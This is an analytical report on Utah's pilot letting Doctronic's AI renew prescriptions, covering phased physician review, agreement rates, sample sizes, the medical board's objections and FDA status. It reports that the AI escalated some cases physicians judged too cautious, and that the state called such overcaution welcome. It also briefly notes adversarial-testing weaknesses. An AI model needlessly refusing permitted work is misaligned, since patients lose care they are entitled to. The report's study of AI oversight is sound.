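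The AI must also escalate if it gets conflicting information, if the case falls outside clinical guidelines, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

Every month Doctronic reports how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, and any complaints or harm it has learned of. It also supplies excerpts from a random sample of cases.

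### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces the physicians' part in three phases:

| Phase | Patients, as signed in October 2025 | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

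Two published accounts of Utah's Doctronic pilot differ from the signed agreement on the early phases. For phase one, a law firm's note, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), describes review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the agreement counts 250 patients in total. For phase two, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal in that phase, and sampling doesn't start until phase three.

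The state has since changed the rule for leaving phase one so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. Under the original rule, blood thinners could have moved into phase two after 250 patients, even if most of those patients wanted allergy tablets. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups follow those classes, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

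Counting prescriptions instead of patients can overstate the evidence about how well the system works. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal. Three renewals for one patient provide less evidence than three for different patients, because one patient's medical history is nearly the same each time.

The agreement also lists the AI's rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum, so the Office has to judge whether a result is good enough after seeing it.

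### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations too cautious. For every 100 requests, that comes to roughly:

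| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first reviewer agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but the second would have renewed | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither would have renewed without more information | 2 |
| Escalated | The physician agreed | 19 |
| Escalated | The physician found this too cautious | 9 |

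The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known that anything was missing. Automation bias could have raised the agreement rate further.

Some disagreement with the AI is normal, because doctors also disagree with each other. In *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials say that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree among themselves. Yet the second reviewer shared about a third of the first reviewer's doubts. If each reviewer had doubted a random 9% of cases, the second would have shared only about 9% of the first's doubts. So some of the cases probably were doubtful, unless the second reviewer saw the first one's objection and was swayed by it.

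After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is weak evidence of how the AI would perform without physician review, because a physician could stop every bad renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The cases where physicians and the AI disagreed are more informative, although it was Doctronic itself that rated their risk as minor to moderate at worst.

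Outside testers found weaknesses in the model's behaviour under adversarial use, and the state pointed to hard stops that prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs.

Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where the AI was too cautious. This would spare some patients an unnecessary consultation, but it could also let through renewals that the AI now rightly escalates. The agreement rate measured before the change would no longer apply. The state, however, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to its data sheet, which Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) reproduces in part.

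The state has started an independent evaluation but does not appear to have published any results by early December. Doctronic's 12-month term ended in October. An extension needs a new decision from the Office, and Utah does not appear to have announced one. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still listed Doctronic among the pilots on 9 October and reported that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

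Doctronic advertises that its AI can renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop" (Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*). The agreement eventually allows this, but in early July physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so the published results come from a supervised system.

### How the counting can decide the result

Utah's later agreements set numerical thresholds in advance. Legion Health, a psychiatry company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for drugs such as common antidepressants for stable patients. Its system may not renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or controlled drugs, and it must escalate any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. According to a summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the first 250 requests before anything goes to a pharmacy and must agree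 with the AI more than 98% of the time. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and must agree more than 99% of the time.

Another company, Nolla Health, has permission to diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams and gels. Its software needs at least 95% agreement and must block every patient it should exclude, such as someone who is pregnant.

Doctronic does not have to meet either company's threshold, but its results show how much depends on the method of counting:

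| How to count agreement | Doctronic's result | At least 95%, as Nolla needs | Over 98%, as Legion needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, including escalations, by the first reviewer | 85% | Fails | Fails |
| Recommended renewals, by the first reviewer | 91% | Fails | Fails |
| Recommended renewals, by at least one of two reviewers | 97% | Passes | Fails |

The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had doubts about, not the ones the first approved, so the "at least one of two" count can only raise the score. If both had to agree, the score could not be higher than 91%.

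An agreement with a threshold should therefore specify who the reviewers are, whether they see the AI's answer first, whether escalations count, and what happens if two reviewers disagree. Nolla's terms come closer to this because two independent physicians must approve every prescription in its first stage.

### What 250 cases can show

To exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements, since five would make the rate exactly 98%. With four, the measured rate is 98.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 96% to 99.4%.

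Luck can therefore affect whether a system passes. A system that physicians would agree with 97% of the time in the long run has about a one in eight chance of passing, and one with a long-run rate of 99% has about a one in nine chance of failing.

The test on 1,000 requests is much more reliable. Legion can have at most nine disagreements, and a system with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass only about one time in 200. But physicians do this review after the pharmacy has received the renewals, so patients may already have the medicine before anyone finds a problem. A more cautious agreement would require more than 250 cases in phase one.

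Agreement rates also give every disagreement the same weight, though four disagreements about vitamin D would matter much less than one overlooked case of mania. Nolla's rule on missed hard stops partly addresses this by counting one kind of dangerous failure separately.

Small numbers are even less informative about rare harm. If 250 renewals cause no serious harm, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, or 120 serious injuries in 10,000 renewals. The rate is probably far lower for most drugs on Doctronic's list, but 250 cases cannot show that. A few months may also be too short, because a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing could renew an unsuitable drug several times before anyone notices the harm.

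### The medical board's demand

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board demanded that the state immediately suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal is a clinical decision and that the prescriber should reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that without this review, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

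The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that physicians were reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It described the board's role as advisory and invited members to look at the pilot's data and help assess future proposals.

The reply was reasonable about phase one, since suspending the pilot would have stopped a service in which a doctor already approved every prescription. It was a much weaker answer to the objection to later phases, when patients will receive medicine that no doctor has approved in advance. The state was also wrong to leave the board out for so long. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the board.

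The American College of Physicians (2026) was also uneasy, and in June it urged the board to press for strong safeguards. An analysis in JAMA Health Forum found little evidence from before the launch, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Doctronic's proposal had cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing an old prescription.

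The board's description of a renewal is also somewhat idealized. In a policy memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) notes that doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Utah's pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without asking the prescriber. Missed medication also causes harm, including an estimated 125,000 or so deaths a year in the United States, according to a figure cited in the memorandum. Nobody yet knows how many of these deaths an AI service could prevent, and the state said in its three-month update that it had no robust evidence of benefits.

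The agreement does not require a comparison with patients who renew through their own doctors, although one could show whether the AI does better or worse than that process.

### Missing records and riskier drugs

The most serious technical objection is that the AI has access to a list of the drugs a patient has collected, but not necessarily to the rest of the health record. It may lack test results showing declining kidney function, a low blood pressure reading, or a hospital letter stopping the drug. The May memorandum acknowledges that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

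Utah considered requiring access to the patient's record, or a free video visit for patients without one. It rejected the requirement because about 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and it might exclude people who need the service most. The state recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have the visit, and ask those who decline why.

The memorandum defends this choice by arguing that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which the record matters most. Yet it goes on to propose new conditions for several drugs that were still on the list:

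| Drug | Condition the state proposed |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, and clopidogrel, which also prevents clots | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every renewal; start with 30 days; require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days, and a physician's review twice a year after that |
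| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | A physician visit at 60 days, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at 90 days |

These conditions are sensible, but they weaken the claim that the list contained only drugs for which the record matters little. The state has since removed flecainide and a headache drug containing butalbital. It has also formed a working group with the medical board, and outside evaluators will assess new proposals.

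The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the limit lifted for renewals. Even without those terms, the company might not be liable. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, said courts have not settled the question, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

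### The FDA's position

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

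This position is awkward because the FDA's guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. Doctronic can operate as long as the agency chooses not to act, but the agency has not authorised the system or found it safe. A hospital in another state would not have Utah's waiver, and it would have no assurance that the FDA would be as lenient with a riskier use.

### What would carry over to riskier decisions

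Prescription renewals are easier to automate than most clinical decisions, for reasons that have little to do with the AI. A clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, and the patient has often taken it for months. If the system's confidence is low, it can pass the case to a doctor, and a patient who asked early enough will still have tablets to take while waiting.

Agreement with doctors is also a less useful measure for harder decisions. Suppose two doctors choose between treating and waiting, and agree in 80% of cases. In the other 20%, a system can match only one of them, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 90%, however good it is. A hospital would need to measure patient outcomes or have a panel settle the right answers first.

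Later review suits prescription renewals because a physician who finds a mistaken renewal the next morning can often cancel it before the patient takes the first tablet. A review the next morning would be too late for a drug given in an emergency. Utah has kept emergency care and unstable patients out of its pilots, and the Office requires more evidence for decisions that could do more harm or are harder to undo.

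A hospital with a riskier system could still use several parts of Utah's approach. It could let each kind of decision advance separately, as Doctronic's groups of medicines now do, and set a numerical threshold before collecting any data. It should also copy the acne pilot's rule that, after a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and physicians go back to reviewing every case. This automatic return to review is safer than letting the system keep its independence until a committee meets.

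The amount of evidence would have to grow with the possible harm. To show that fewer than one case in 1,000 leads to serious harm, a hospital needs about 3,000 cases with no serious harm.

If the hospital with the drafting assistant receives 50 questions about doses a week, collecting 3,000 would take 60 weeks. The hospital could not safely save time by reviewing replies after they are sent, because that would be too late for a missed dose. It could begin by letting the assistant immediately send a pharmacist-approved reply that contains no dose, while the question still goes to the pharmacist.
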